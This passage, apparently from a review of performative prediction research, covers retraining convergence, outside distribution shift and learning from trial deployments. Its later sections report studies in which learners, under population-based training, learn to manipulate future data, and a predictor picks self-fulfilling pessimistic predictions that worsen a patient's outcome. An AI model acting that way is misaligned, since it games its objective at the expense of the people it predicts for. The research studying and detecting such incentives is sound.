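In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) prove a general result of this kind for models that answer yes or no. One of their examples is a patient whose disease is more likely to progress after a pessimistic prediction, perhaps because of stress. If the original probability of progression is p, it becomes (1 − a)p + a after a pessimistic prediction and stays at p after an optimistic one. A learner that knows a can reweight the original records to get an unbiased estimate of any prediction rule's error rate once it is in use. Kirev and colleagues show that any family of rules learnable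 from ordinary data stays learnable under reactions of this linear form. They extend the result to some reactions that also change the patients' recorded characteristics, provided that the old records cover the new cases.

Partial knowledge of the reaction leaves an error that more records can't remove. In the case they study, four numbers describe the reaction. If the learner knows each only to within a range, and the widths of the ranges add up to w, then for any learning method there are cases in which, with probability at least one half, its error rate exceeds the best possible by at least w/4. Similarly, if the car's engineers knew only that the slope was between 0.15 and 0.35, the best setting could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.3.

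Without such knowledge, the team can experiment across deployments, but comparing one release with the next can mislead in two ways. First, something else may have changed. If roadworks make drivers yield by an extra 0.25 in the second month, the slope appears to be 0.5, the calculated loss becomes −θ, and the team would conclude that making the car more assertive always reduces the loss. Second, drivers may need time to adapt. If the team measures when drivers have made only 40% of the adjustment, the slope appears to be 0.1 and the calculated optimum is 1.25.

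The team can separate the effect of the settings from that of the roadworks by randomly assigning different settings to cars and running them at the same time. But if drivers respond to the fleet's reputation rather than to the individual car, the team has to assign settings to whole cities, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

A causal model can reduce the experimentation needed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, recall a well-known case in which a model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so using the prediction to justify milder treatment would have been dangerous. A model that includes treatment as a cause can separate its effect from that of asthma. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support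 Systems* (2024) uses this approach to predict what would happen if nobody used the system. Under the paper's assumptions, this prediction stays the same when the team retrains on data collected after deployment, but it doesn't minimise performative risk. A hospital may still want this prediction, because a nurse deciding who needs follow-up care has to know who would return without it.

### Changes from outside

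Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the model's influence with changes that would have happened anyway. In round t, the data come from the mixture

(1 − α) × D(θ) + α × P

where P is a distribution that the model can't affect. Both P and its share α may change from round to round.

Retraining converges more easily when the deployed model leaves a share α of the data unaffected. The condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), using the smallest value of α over time. Suppose drivers who know the fleet yield by 1 + 1.5θ on average, but half of the recorded encounters involve visitors who always yield by 1. The overall average is then 1 + 0.75θ, and under retraining θ converges to 4 instead of growing without limit.

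Outside changes also move the stable setting. If the visitors began to yield by 1.1, it would rise by 0.2. Without feedback it would rise by only 0.05, so the drivers' response makes the change four times as large. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining's total extra loss, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most proportional to the starting model's distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when the outside world changes slowly.

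A team can try to compete with the optimal model by deploying slightly altered versions of its own model and measuring how the loss changes. The bound on the extra loss relative to the optimal model after T rounds grows with d√T, where d is the number of parameters, and with the total movement of the optimum. The bound also requires the performative risk to be convex in every round. This approach could be practical for a car with one setting, but for a network with millions of parameters the bound is too weak to be useful unless the team varies only a few of them.

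### What retraining converges to

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. On average, the watch time of video x is

s(x) + βf(x)

where f(x) is the prediction, β is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is a stable signal, such as the video's quality, that doesn't depend on the model. (This β is unrelated to the one in the convergence condition.) Hardt adds a penalty δf(x)² to the squared error, which pulls every prediction towards zero. Each round then gives

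new f(x) = (s(x) + βf(x)) / (1 + δ)

Retraining converges to a constant multiple of s(x) whenever the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. Engineers normally use such penalties to prevent overfitting, but here the penalty weakens the feedback.

The penalty preserves the ranking of the videos but not the predicted watch times. The result is therefore less useful for the car, which has a single setting and nothing to rank. With a slope of 1.5, retraining settles at θ = 2 when the penalty is δ = 1 and at θ = 0.67 when δ = 2, so the team's choice of penalty largely determines how assertive the car is.

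Even the ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose a good video has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.2, while a mediocre one has a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.8. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1.25 and 2.5, so the mediocre video ranks higher. For this case, Hardt shows that two successive updates reveal the feedback for each video whose prediction changed, so a platform could recover the signals and correct the ranking. This is the same method as comparing two releases of the car, and Hardt notes that it fails if the signal or the feedback changes over time in unknown ways.

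### From a trial group to everyone

A company usually tests a model on some people before releasing it to everyone, and people may change their behavior in response to it at either stage. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a company can learn from the trial about the full release. In its example, a company first tests a navigation app in San Francisco. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the app predicts but drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite, so the predictions fail only after the full release.

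Rodemann and colleagues' limits on the error grow with the share of the trial group that reacts, so the data guarantee less about anyone else when the model changes them more. Repeated retraining on the trial group loosens the guarantee further, but it also gives the company more chances to measure how many people react. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the first model, trained before anyone reacted, and using the later rounds to estimate the size of the reaction. This advice suits a company that knows almost nothing about how people will respond. But in the car example, where everyone responds alike, keeping the first model would mean staying at θ = 0, the worst setting in the table.

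German employment records illustrate the theory. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded characteristic change within 14 days. The theory guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's error on the whole population exceeds its error on the sample by no more than 0.30. Of that 0.30, 0.29 comes from the changes and 0.01 from the limited sample size. The guarantee is loose, because a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have an error of only 0.69 on the same scale.

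The people and the changes in these records are real, but the records contain no predictions from a deployed model, so they can't show that a model caused the changes. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated which people received job training and assumed that it always worked. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated people's reactions, using real loan data but calculating how applicants would alter their finances. Kirev and colleagues used simulated reactions too, and applied their formulas to loan and income data. The results described here from Hardt and from Lee and Zrnic are mathematical.

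Hardt cites a 2024 study of online search, *An Engine Not a Camera*, by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and himself, as evidence from a real system that a model's influence can be too large to treat as a small correction. Kirev and colleagues mention the same study as an example of randomised experiments in real settings, and suggest using such data in future work. Real traffic offers only indirect evidence. The studies of following distance compared automated cars with human drivers, so they don't show how drivers respond when a fleet switches to a new version.

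### When training rewards a model for changing its data

Suppose the car company releases versions with θ at 1, 4/3 and 2 in three similar cities and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It will keep θ = 2, which has the lowest loss because it makes other drivers yield more. If the loss also included a penalty of 2 for each unit of yielding, the best setting would be θ = 1, below even the stable one. Whether a performatively optimal model is desirable therefore depends on what its loss function measures.

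Predictions can have the same problem. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of disease progression and the strength of the stress effect, a, is 0.5. An optimistic prediction will be right 60% of the time, but a pessimistic one raises the chance of progression to 70% and so will be right 70% of the time. A learner that minimises performative risk will choose the pessimistic prediction, even though it makes the patient more likely to get worse. In Kirev and colleagues' simulations, accuracy rose as high as 100% when the effect was very strong, because the learner chose predictions that were certain to come true.

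That learner knew how people would react. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to shift its data without anyone telling it that this was possible. A model has an incentive to shift its data if doing so would improve its score, and they call that incentive hidden if the training method can't detect it.

In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always guessing zero then gives an average total squared error of 2. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises its average error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

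Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never used this trick. Gradient descent reduces the error in the current round, and moving the second guess away from zero increases that error. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes some of their training settings. Learners that happened to guess above 0.5 had lower errors in later rounds, so the method copied them. With large populations, the learners often came to use the trick, although the loss function had not changed.

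In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. The agent is meant to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training again often produced cooperation.

Q-learning did the same in three of five runs, without a population. The agent couldn't see its own previous action, which affected its current reward. Because it usually repeated that action, most of the times it cooperated came after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and most of the times it defected came after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. This made cooperating look better than it was as a single choice. The agent's habit was a confounder, much like the expert's knowledge in the two-box game.

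The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of each learner's influence goes to another learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in both tests, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

It did not work well in the third experiment, a simulated news service. Showing an article always increased that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%.

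The experiments show that a change in the training method can expose a hidden incentive. Selecting the best performers was enough to do this, and the learners didn't need to plan or understand their influence. The experiments don't show how often training changes do this in commercial systems, because the models were tiny and the researchers designed every environment so that the models could shift the data. In the news service, readers' interests shifted even without population-based training, so hiding the incentive doesn't prevent such shifts.

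*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, an online discussion from 2019, had raised the same question about systems that learn by predicting missing text. The post argued that such a system might choose answers that make its later inputs easier to predict. A commenter replied that gradient descent only moves a model towards what it has observed, so the model should settle on predictions that are consistent with their own effects, without searching for the most predictable world. This is essentially the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. The first test by Krueger and colleagues supports the commenter for plain gradient descent. The post's author answered that a more capable system might work out its influence by reasoning instead of trial and error, which none of these small learners could do.

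High accuracy after deployment doesn't rule out such influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape its data even when no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from the real outcomes. A company could check for this influence by withholding the model from randomly chosen cities and comparing how people behave there and elsewhere.
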